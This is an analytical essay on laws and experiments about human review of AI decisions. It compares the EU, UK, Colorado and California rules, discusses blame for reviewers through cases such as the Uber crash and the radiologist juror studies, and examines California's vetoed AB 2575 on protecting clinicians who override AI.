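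California's privacy regulations set a stricter test, which applies from January 2027 to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. Review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If she meets all three conditions, the regulations' duties don't apply to the technology, according to Zweifel-Keegan. An employer could therefore satisfy SB 947 by checking the scanner log and still fail the privacy test.

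### What a deployer could satisfy on paper

The table compares each law's criteria for the reviewer. For the GDPR, it includes the regulators' guidelines and the Amsterdam judgment, and for Colorado, it lists the evidence that helps rebut the presumption.

| Law | Authority | Competence | Time | Evidence beyond the output | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, with training | Perhaps, as "support" | No | System logs |
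| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Not specified | All relevant data | Proof of real involvement |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Information for the affected person |
| Colorado | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and substantial | Proof of independent review |
| California SB 947 | A veto | Not specified | Not specified | Optional | Notice to the employee and proof of compliance |
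| California privacy rules | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Any that is relevant | Not part of the test |

Suppose the warehouse manager has had training and can reject any recommendation, but she spends 20 seconds on the scanner log and signs. Her employer could probably satisfy SB 947, and might also satisfy the parts of the AI Act about competence and authority. Under the GDPR, the employer would have trouble showing that she did more than the specialists at Uber. In Colorado, it could argue that the raw scanner data are information other than the AI's output, but it would struggle to show that 20 seconds was the time reasonably necessary to decide whether a worker keeps their job.

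Authority and competence are the easiest requirements to meet on paper. A deployer can write the power to override into a job description and buy reviewers a training course. Neither step shows that a reviewer can disagree with the system without getting into trouble with her manager, or that she knows where the system tends to make mistakes.

Review time is harder to fake, because a deployer's own software may record when a reviewer opens and closes a case. Cigna disputes that its doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, but such a figure is damaging whatever the reviewers' job descriptions say. A long recorded time is weaker evidence of real review, since a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

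Records of independent evidence are useful if they are specific. A reviewer could write "I reviewed the file" under every decision, but only someone who had looked could write "the payslip of 3 March shows £900, not £1,900". Colorado's use of past overrides as evidence is riskier. To create evidence of independence, an employer or its lawyer could encourage recruiters to reject a few recommendations each month, whether or not they had looked at the cases closely, and those overrides could make decisions worse.

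Penalties also affect whether a deployer conducts a real review or only documents one. Uber's fine was large enough to justify paying for many reviewers. Under SB 947 the civil penalty is $500 per violation, so 1,000 unlawful dismissals would cost $500,000 if each counted as one violation. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and court orders, but a dismissed worker can't sue under the law herself. She has to persuade an official to take up her case, despite having received a notice that a human reviewed the decision.

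## Who is blamed when a reviewed decision turns out wrong?

Proof that a person reviewed a decision helps a deployer comply with these laws, but it also identifies somebody to blame if the decision was wrong. After Uber's self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, not the company. Reviewers also have reason to fear disagreeing with an AI. In experiments, mock jurors judged a doctor who missed a disease that an AI had found more harshly than one who missed it without using an AI.

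### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, people blame the operator nearest to the accident, even if she had little control over it, and still consider the machine sound.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disengaged and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the crew never regained control. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated planes. American news reports focused more on the crew's confusion than on the sensors. Airbus already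 knew they could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks aviation rules encourage this kind of blame. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even in circumstances that few pilots could manage. In that case, only the pilot can have failed. A deployer of an AI system could likewise treat every bad decision as the reviewer's failure because she had a chance to reject the recommendation.

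Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were against its manufacturer. The technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the software. Elish expects operators to be more exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and highly publicised. Her article is about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States. A few famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

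### The Arizona crash

The 2018 Uber crash is a harder test of Elish's argument, because the driver had a real chance to prevent it. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night when Uber's software detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, Fortune (2019) reported.

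Uber had also designed the system not to make an emergency stop to reduce the impact of an unavoidable collision. The company relied on the safety driver to intervene, and it had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes.

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down for much of the approach. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Police said she had been watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). The NTSB attributed her distraction to her personal phone.

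Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days, on undisclosed terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber shared the blame because it put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

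NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. Vasquez therefore did not need to respond instantly, although a law journal article, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to do so in such a situation. NTSB also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had no effective measures against that complacency. Her distraction and Uber's lack of effective measures both contributed to the death, and Uber could have foreseen her distraction.

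Elish's argument fits the criminal case better than the other consequences of the crash. Only the driver was charged, although Uber had decided how the car would brake and how many people would watch it. But Uber also received some of the blame. It paid a settlement, the state's governor barred it from further tests, and NTSB attributed several contributing causes of the crash to Uber's poor safety culture. NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages, so its criticism had no direct effect on what Uber owed.

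### Whom an affected person can sue

Someone harmed by a reviewed decision may have a claim against the reviewer, her employer or the developer. Countries differ on the details and on how much weight they give to the argument that a human made the final decision.

To win a negligence claim against a reviewer, the affected person must generally show that the reviewer owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that American and German courts both use this framework for doctors. A reviewer breaches the duty if she does not act as a competent person would have in the same circumstances. She is sued because she made the final decision, so having made it is no defence. She can instead argue that a careful person with the same information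 and time would have made the same decision.

American courts often judge carefulness with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. Somebody is negligent if she omits a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose checking a recommendation costs 5, one recommendation in 100 is wrong, and a wrong one costs 1,000. The expected loss is 10, so skipping the check looks negligent. But if the check catches only 40 percent of errors, it prevents an expected loss of just 4 and isn't worth its cost. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, gives an extreme case. If a hospital buys an AI because it finds tumours that doctors can't see, no amount of effort will let a doctor verify its output by eye.

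An employer must usually pay for harm that its staff negligently cause in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It can't avoid liability by saying that a human made the decision, because that human was its employee. But if the reviewer did everything a careful person could do in the four minutes she had, she was not negligent, and the employer isn't liable for her conduct. The claimant then has to show that the employer itself was careless, for example by allowing only four minutes. In response, the employer can present the reviewer as the precaution it took. The EDPS warns against using reviewers this way, saying that a human in the process shouldn't serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

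Product liability can make a developer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The developer can argue that its software only gave advice and that the harm came from a trained person's decision to follow it. SCHUFA made a similar argument about its credit scores and lost, though under data protection law. The argument is strongest when the reviewer had evidence that the recommendation was wrong and time to read it. It is weak when nobody in the reviewer's position could have noticed the fault, as with the Therac-25, or when the developer knew that most users would follow the output. According to Htin, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that an AI system caused the harm if its complexity makes the causal link excessively difficult to explain, unless the developer rebuts that presumption.

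A claimant can still lose against all three. The reviewer may have been careful given the four minutes she had, the employer may persuade the court that four minutes was reasonable, and the developer may blame the reviewer.

### Blamed either way

A reviewer can get into trouble for following wrong advice and for rejecting right advice. Htin gives the example of social workers who use predictive algorithms in child welfare. If they override the system and a tragedy follows, people blame them for ignoring the data. If they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for enforcing its bias.

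For doctors, rejecting correct advice seems to be the greater risk. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist sued by a patient or the patient's family. The radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case, including one in which the radiologist had no AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the disease or missed it too, with or without information about how often it was wrong.

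Each participant then answered one question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" In the brain bleed case, 56.3 percent said no when there was no AI, 50.0 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 percent when the AI had found it. In the lung cancer case, the share who said no was also highest when the AI had found the cancer, at 78.7 percent, compared with about 64 or 65 percent in the other two versions (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*).

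Agreement with an AI did little by itself to protect the radiologist, since the difference between having no AI and having one that made the same mistake could easily be due to chance. Agreement protected the radiologist much more when participants learned that only 1 percent of the AI's "no disease" results were wrong. The share who found against the radiologist then fell to 34.0 percent for the bleed and 56.4 percent for the cancer. Participants were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had contradicted the AI if they learned that half of its positive results were false.

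Bernstein suggests that people assume AI gets everything right and feel more sympathy for radiologists once they know it doesn't. That could explain the effect of the 50 percent figure. It explains the effect of the 1 percent figure less well, because that figure shows that the AI was very reliable when it reported no disease. Jurors given that figure may have thought that if such a good system missed the bleed, a careful doctor could miss it too. The 50 percent figure is a doubtful defence on its merits, because if half of the flagged brain bleeds are real, a radiologist has a very good reason to look again before dismissing one.

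In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, the same team varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist dismissed it. Nearly 75 percent of jurors found that he had failed in his duty when he read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53 percent when he had also read it beforehand (Penn State Health News, 2026, *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). This could encourage hospitals to require two readings, which could make doctors easier to defend in court without making their diagnoses more accurate. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation caught no more of its errors.

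Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment instead of diagnosis. They analysed ratings by 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians represented the people who would decide such cases in Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. All participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

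In all three groups, the lowest average rating went to the doctor who rejected an AI's recommendation of standard care. That doctor had departed from both the AI and normal practice, so isolating the effect of the AI requires comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Americans rated the doctor who gave the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the doctor gave it against the AI's advice. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. At either dose, the doctor who followed the AI was rated 0.42 points higher, although the patient was harmed in every case. The pattern was less consistent in the German groups.

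These results give a doctor worried about lawsuits a reason to agree with the AI even when her own judgment is better. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says the burden then falls on patients, who have to undergo further tests, and on everyone who pays for health care. If 99 of every 100 flags a radiologist would dismiss are false, she would have to send 99 patients without the disease for more tests to avoid the one lawsuit she might lose. Some extra caution can still be good for patients. At Northwell, about one in seven dismissed flags was a real clot.

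*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer could later find evidence that the doctor dismissed a flag. It also cites a survey in which 41 percent of European radiologists expected to bear legal responsibility for an AI's harmful result, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

None of the mock jurors heard a full trial with witnesses and opposing lawyers, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. The radiology experiments also covered only missed disease. They can't show how jurors would treat a doctor who accepted a false alarm and gave a healthy patient a dangerous treatment.

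### What reviewers blame themselves for

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible reviewers feel when an AI system narrows their choices. In a simulation, 274 people watched ten videos of a delivery drone in trouble, for example because of bad weather. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out unsafe ones to leave four, two or one.

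In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else and saw a weaker link between their action and the crash. But people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

Nobody could have prevented that crash, so the people with a choice felt more responsible even though they had no more control over the result. This is a small-scale version of Elish's argument in which the operator blames herself. A deployer therefore can't use its reviewers' sense of responsibility as evidence that they have real power. The deployer could give them two options that wouldn't help, and they might still feel that the outcome was up to them. Faas and colleagues warn designers against the temptation to do this.

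People with only one option could reject it, but participants in every group rarely rejected all the available actions. Rejecting them all could not have rescued the drone. A caseworker who may refuse to sign but can't correct the decision or send it back is in a similar position.

It is less clear whether people shifted the blame to the machine. The paper's abstract reports that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ. The participants were online volunteers who knew that no real drone would crash, so they may have felt less responsible than a professional would.

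### Tying blame to control

The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes that civil liability should depend on who really had control, which may not be the person who signed. Her paper compares Spanish and French law, and Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) gives its main argument. A court would ask whether the reviewer had access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it and effective power to intervene. It would also ask whether the reviewer used that control. Records help to prove these points, but Silva Urdaneta doesn't treat them as a form of control.

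Suppose a benefits caseworker approves an AI's wrong accusation of fraud because the payslip that would disprove it is in a database she can't open. Her lack of access would give her a good defence, but it would not automatically make her employer or the developer liable. The court would ask who decided that caseworkers couldn't see payslips, and whether seeing them would have changed the result.

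Under a doctrine called loss of chance, French and Spanish courts can sometimes base compensation on the probability that a proper review would have prevented the loss. If that probability was 40 percent and the loss was €10,000, a court might award €4,000. A reviewer's measured catch rate could then help the court set the amount.

Vasquez would probably have met all four conditions, since she could see the road, knew her job, and had a brake and a steering wheel. But she lacked sustained attention, which Sterz and colleagues treat separately as part of self-control. Silva Urdaneta's list has no separate condition for attention or time, so a court would have to include them in the "real possibility" of contradicting the system. Otherwise an employer could meet the conditions by showing a reviewer every document and giving her full authority, even while sending her 400 files a day.

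Htin would keep negligence as the main test but define more precisely what deployers and developers must do. Deployers would have to design the work around what people can manage and train reviewers on how the system fails as well as how to use it. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it could show it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Deployers and developers would both have to monitor the system after release and report failures.

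The economic argument for this is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer can fix a fault once, while thousands of reviewers would each have to look for it in every case. Htin prefers this to strict liability, under which developers would pay even if they had been careful, because he fears strict liability would discourage innovation and open-source development. Without strict liability, however, someone harmed by a carefully made system may receive nothing.

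Htin's proposal could also reward paperwork, because a developer with complete NIST documents might have a good defence even if its system was hard to oversee. Htin would require deployers to show reviewers the system's uncertainty and the data that influenced it most, but in several of the experiments above, such displays did not improve decisions. Requiring deployers to test whether the displays help reviewers catch more errors would be more useful than requiring the displays themselves.

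### Would protected reviewers take less care?

Liability is supposed to make people careful. If reviewers know that nobody can blame them, some may stop checking, and the people affected by their decisions would lose a safeguard. A rule against blaming a worker for failing to override an AI, such as the one in California's AB 2575, is open to this objection.

Under a rule that ties blame to control, a reviewer would still be answerable for a wrong decision if she had the file, the time and the power to correct it but didn't open the file. To blame her, an employer would have to show that she had all three, which it can hardly do if it has never tested whether its reviewers can catch errors.

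The threat of blame also does little to make reviewers more careful if it mainly rewards them for agreeing with the AI. Jurors in the mock trials judged the radiologist more favorably when the AI had also missed the disease, whether or not he had examined the scan more carefully. A hospital that wants its doctors to think independently has to offer some protection to those who disagree with the AI for good reasons and turn out to be wrong.

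None of these experiments tested whether legal protection makes reviewers careless. In the drone experiment, people who had only one option felt less responsible and decided faster, but they had almost nothing to decide. Reviewers with real choices might behave differently, and many would still worry about the people affected and their own professional reputation.

Employers would have more reason to be careful if they had to compensate claimants, and would be more likely to give caseworkers more time for each file. Caseworkers can't give themselves that time, however much they fear a lawsuit.

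## What protection does a reviewer need in order to disagree?

A reviewer who decides carefully needs protection from punishment whether she follows the AI or overrides it. If she and her manager disagree about how careful she was, she also needs someone else to hear the dispute. In 2026 California's legislature passed a bill, AB 2575, that would have given many health workers some of this protection. Hospitals said it would stop them from dealing with dangerous mistakes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

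### How employers make disagreement costly

In March 2025, the Associated Press reported on Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. Software had flagged a new patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient was on dialysis, which meant so much fluid could be dangerous. He said that when he raised this, the supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. The patient got a slower infusion only because a nearby doctor stepped in.

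Nurses often disagree with hospital software, according to a survey by National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States. More than 2,300 nurses answered it between January and March 2024. Half said their employers used software to work out how much care patients needed, which helps decide how many nurses a ward gets. Of those nurses, 69 percent said the results didn't match their own assessments. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer. We also can't tell from this figure who was right, or how many nurses got into trouble for disagreeing.

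An employer can also discourage disagreement by setting a target. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth's algorithm predicted how long older patients would need to stay in rehabilitation after leaving hospital. According to internal documents and former employees, managers told the staff who tracked these patients' progress to keep stays within 3 percent of the predicted number of days, and later within 1 percent. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. For an employee with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, a 1 percent target would allow a total of 10 days of leeway, which one patient with a bad infection could use up.

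UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide to what care a patient might need, and that the company based coverage decisions on Medicare's rules and the terms of the patient's plan. Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota the same month. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of their claims but let them pursue the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients. The ruling didn't settle whether the algorithm had made the decisions in practice.

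A penalty for disagreeing changes how sure a reviewer must be before she overrides. Let *q* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *A* the harm of accepting a wrong one and *R* the harm of overturning a right one. As in the debt example, she should override when *q* is greater than *R*/(*A* + *R*). Now suppose she cares about both harms, but every override also costs her *t* in lost pay or trouble with her manager. She will override only when

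*q* > (*R* + *t*)/(*A* + *R*)

Suppose a reviewer assigns a harm of 10 both to accepting a wrong recommendation and to overriding a correct one. A penalty of 6 for every override raises how sure she must be that the recommendation is wrong before she overrides it, from 50 to 80 percent. With a penalty of 10, she won't override even a recommendation that she knows is wrong. A target for agreement with the AI has the same effect because it counts every override against her, including the correct ones.

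Logs can create the same pressure. A manager can use a record meant for finding software faults to identify the staff who disagree most. An override rate is poor evidence against them, because careless and careful reviewers can have the same rate, as the radiologists who looked for lung clots probably did.

### What AB 2575 would have changed

AB 2575 covered workers who provide direct patient care when they used a clinical decision support system, which it defined as AI that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), barred employers from retaliating against these workers "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," the system's output. A worker who thought her employer had broken this rule could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The commissioner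 could investigate, order temporary relief and fine the employer.

In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, described it as affirming a right to override unsafe AI. The bill's text was narrower. It declared that workers should be free to use their professional judgment but didn't require hospitals to give them any means of overriding the software. It mainly protected workers from their employers afterwards.

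Many reviewers would have had no protection. naviHealth's staff worked for an insurer and probably didn't provide direct patient care. Many nurses in the survey disagreed with software that only sets staffing levels, and that software might not have counted as clinical decision support.

The ban on retaliation protected workers who relied on the technology as well as those who overrode it. An early version included a policy that workers shouldn't suffer for relying in good faith on technology their employer had approved, according to an April analysis by the state's Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Protecting both choices is sensible, because if a hospital could punish a nurse for following a wrong recommendation but not for overriding a right one, she would have a reason to override whenever she was in doubt.

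The final text kept a worker's duties to meet the standard of care, exercise independent judgment and follow the employer's written procedures, so a nurse who dismissed an alert without looking at the patient could still face discipline. But a policy requiring staff to accept the AI's output didn't count as a procedure they had to follow. The protocol in Nevada shows how hard this exception could be to apply. A hospital would call the protocol an ordinary rule for treating sepsis, while the nurse could call it an order to obey the software that diagnosed the sepsis.

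The word "solely" was the bill's biggest weakness for workers. A manager annoyed by a nurse's overrides can often find another complaint, such as late paperwork, and then the override is no longer the only reason for punishing her. The March version was broader, banning retaliation because of an override "or request to override", according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2575* (2026). The final text didn't mention requests, so it might not have protected a nurse who, like Hart, asked a supervisor before acting.

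By the end of August, legislators had also removed the workers' right to information, along with all the disclosure duties. The June version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), would have let staff ask their employer for a list of the clinical AI systems it used and a summary of each system's intended use, known risks, training data, validation and performance. The hospitals complained that these disclosures would create paperwork without informing anyone, especially for older software that doesn't work like a modern AI model. That may be true of some of the fields, but nurses need to know where a system tends to fail so they can decide when to doubt it.

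The rest of AB 2575 dealt with lawsuits. A superseding cause is a later event so important that it frees whoever acted earlier from liability. Suppose an AI wrongly recommends sending a patient home, and a nurse accepts the recommendation. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override it was a superseding cause, so the developer owes the patient nothing. The bill would have barred developers and deployers from using this defence. California already prevents them from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, which gives them even more reason to blame the person who failed to stop it.

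The bill would not have made the nurse immune. A defendant could still present evidence that she shared the fault, and a jury might assign 30 percent of it to her and 70 percent to the developer. A defendant could also present the warnings it had given, so a developer whose manual told clinicians to verify every output could have cited that instruction in its defence, even if nobody had time to follow it.

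### Could hospitals still act on a dangerous override?

Opponents of AB 2575 included the state's main associations of doctors and hospitals, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Doctors opposed the bill even though it would have protected many of them too. In an 18 August letter to senators, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (California Hospital Association, 2026), the opposing coalition argued that a hospital would risk liability if it responded to a harmful override with discipline, further training or peer review (clinicians examining a colleague's work).

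Suppose a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert and the patient dies. If she misread the chart, she may make the same mistake next week. The hospital has to find out quickly what went wrong, and may need to take her off the ward while it does. If a law made managers hesitate to do this, another patient could die.

The bill's text addresses much of this. Even the June version kept the worker's duty to meet the standard of care. After the letter, the Senate amended the bill three more times. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that on 28 August the Senate refused to pass the bill, with 18 votes in favour and 10 against, and then agreed to reconsider it. The final version also preserved the duty to follow the rules of a hospital's medical staff, the body through which doctors review one another. It let the commissioner consider evidence that the employer had acted for another reason, such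 as the worker's failure to meet one of these duties.

The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* still summarises the bill as one that would have prohibited action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". That is true only if the override was the sole reason for the action. A careful override can end badly, and a nurse shouldn't lose her job for bad luck. If she was careless, the hospital could have disciplined her for that.

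But an override and a lapse in care can be the same act. The nurse who dismissed the sepsis alert would say the hospital punished her for overriding the AI, and the hospital would say it punished her for misreading the chart. Somebody may then have to judge whether she misread it. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto on 30 September. He objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions of clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He didn't discuss the ban on the superseding-cause defence in his message.

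The bill tried to avoid this problem by stating that the commissioner didn't have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and that the commissioner's findings wouldn't settle a malpractice or licensing case. In many disputes, the commissioner could have compared the employer's treatment of the worker with its treatment of others, which requires no clinical expertise. If a hospital fires a nurse for a wrong override but only retrains colleagues who follow equally wrong recommendations, it is probably punishing the disagreement. Without such a comparison, though, the commissioner would have had to either take the hospital's word or judge the nurse's care. Newsom's objection to who would decide was therefore fair, but a panel of clinicians could have answered the medical question and left the commissioner to judge the employer's motive.

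The commissioner's power to order temporary relief deserved more attention. The commissioner could have told a hospital to keep things as they were until an investigation ended, which might have meant returning a nurse to a ward where her managers thought she was dangerous. A better rule would let the hospital move her to other work on full pay until clinicians had reviewed the case. That would protect patients without punishing her before anyone knew whether she was wrong.

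The hospitals' letter also said that clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility". If so, they need to be able to use that oversight without risking their jobs. Even after the veto, other laws protect some nurses who override unsafe AI, so National Nurses United went too far when it said, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, that the veto gave hospitals "a green light" to discipline them.

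### The protection that exists

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed staff can still exercise independent professional judgment when an AI system informs a patient's care. The law also bars these providers from letting AI independently perform work that legally requires a licence, or direct unlicensed staff in that work (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions wanted that year, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

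*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the new law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". The law goes further than AB 2575 in one respect, because software that gave nurses no way to reject its output could violate it. But it doesn't ban retaliation or let punished workers bring their own complaints. Medical boards can act against a doctor who violates the law, and licensing boards can go to court when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. A hospital that let nurses override the AI but then gave them bad evaluations for doing so might be failing to take reasonable steps, but the nurses would have to persuade someone else to pursue the case.

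California's SB 947 doesn't fill the gap, because it protects workers whom an AI recommends punishing, not workers who overrule one.

Whistleblower laws protect reporting a problem, which is different from deciding a case. Under section 1278.5 of California's Health and Safety Code, a hospital may not retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care. If a hospital knows about a complaint and punishes the person who made it within 120 days, the law presumes retaliation unless the hospital can rebut it. A nurse who reports that the sepsis software ignores dialysis would have a good claim to this protection. If she only clicks "override" on one alert, it is much less clear that she has complained about anything. Nurses who override a system because it seems faulty therefore have both a legal and a practical reason to report the fault separately.

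The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects someone who had reasonable grounds to believe her report was true, even if it turns out to be mistaken, and lets her go straight to an outside authority. If her employer punishes her afterwards, the employer has to prove it had another reason. A benefits caseworker could use the directive to report that her office gives reviewers no real power to reject an AI's output. She couldn't use it merely because she disagreed with a recommendation, since a system can comply with the Act and still be wrong about a claimant.

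A union contract can protect reviewers in any field. Many American contracts allow an employer to discipline a worker only for just cause, and let the union take a dispute to an independent arbitrator. The arbitrator can ask whether the worker knew the rule, whether the employer investigated fairly and whether it treated other workers the same way. The two sides can also choose an arbitrator who knows the work, which would address Newsom's concern about expertise. But most American workers have no union contract, and an employer may still argue that ignoring a tool it bought was just cause for discipline. A contract that explicitly protects good-faith overrides would leave less room for that argument.

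The Right to Override Act was introduced in Congress in October 2025. AB 2575 and AB 1979 show why a right to override needs support from other rules. A nurse needs software that lets her override a recommendation, and she needs protection from retaliation so that she isn't afraid to do so.

### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

For half a century, aviation has protected people who report errors. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

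The Aviation Safety Reporting System began soon afterwards. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, paid for the system but chose NASA to run it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

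The FAA also gives people a reason to report. It won't fine a pilot or suspend her licence for a violation if she sent NASA a report within ten days, even if it learns of the violation in some other way. The violation must have been inadvertent, she must not have had another in the previous five years, and the incident must not show that she lacks the competence to fly. This last condition addresses the hospitals' objection, because the regulator can still deal with a pilot who isn't fit for the job while honest mistakes remain protected.

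Airlines also record data from routine flights, much as a hospital's software records overrides. In a typical programme, analysts see only that a plane approached a certain runway too fast. Only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can identify the crew and contact them to ask what happened. The FAA has promised not to use data from approved programmes for enforcement, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. A hospital could handle its override log this way. The team that maintains the sepsis alert needs to know that 40 nurses overrode it for dialysis patients, but it doesn't need their names.

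Denmark provides some of the clearest evidence that protection increases reporting. A law passed in 2001 gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment for most mistakes if they reported them promptly. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. An increase in mistakes couldn't explain such a large rise, so controllers must have left many mistakes unreported before. The law also made it an offence not to report, which may account for some of the increase. A rise in reports also doesn't prove that flights became safer.

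A pilot has a strong reason to be careful even if nobody can punish her, because a mistake may kill her. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a benefit loses nothing, so protection for reviewers like her needs to come with regular checks of their work. Aviation's protections mainly cover people who admit a mistake after the event, whereas a reviewer needs protection when she disagrees, before anybody knows who is right.

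### Designing protection for reviewers

An employer should judge a reviewer's decision by what she knew when she made it. Suppose she overrides the AI in 100 cases where the evidence gives a 70 percent chance that it is wrong. She will correct about 70 errors and add about 30, leaving about 40 fewer people with a wrong decision. If her employer punishes her for each of the 30, she will soon learn to override only when she is nearly certain. The same standard should protect a reviewer who checked the file, found no problem and accepted a recommendation that turned out to be wrong.

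Good faith needs a definition, because otherwise managers will use their own. A workable definition is that the reviewer looked at the evidence she could reasonably get, had a reason connected with the case, and didn't knowingly make a wrong decision. This would exclude someone who rejects every recommendation because she dislikes the software, and someone who accepts every recommendation to finish early. It also shouldn't protect a reviewer who discriminates. AB 2575 likewise kept a separate legal duty on licensed professionals not to discriminate.

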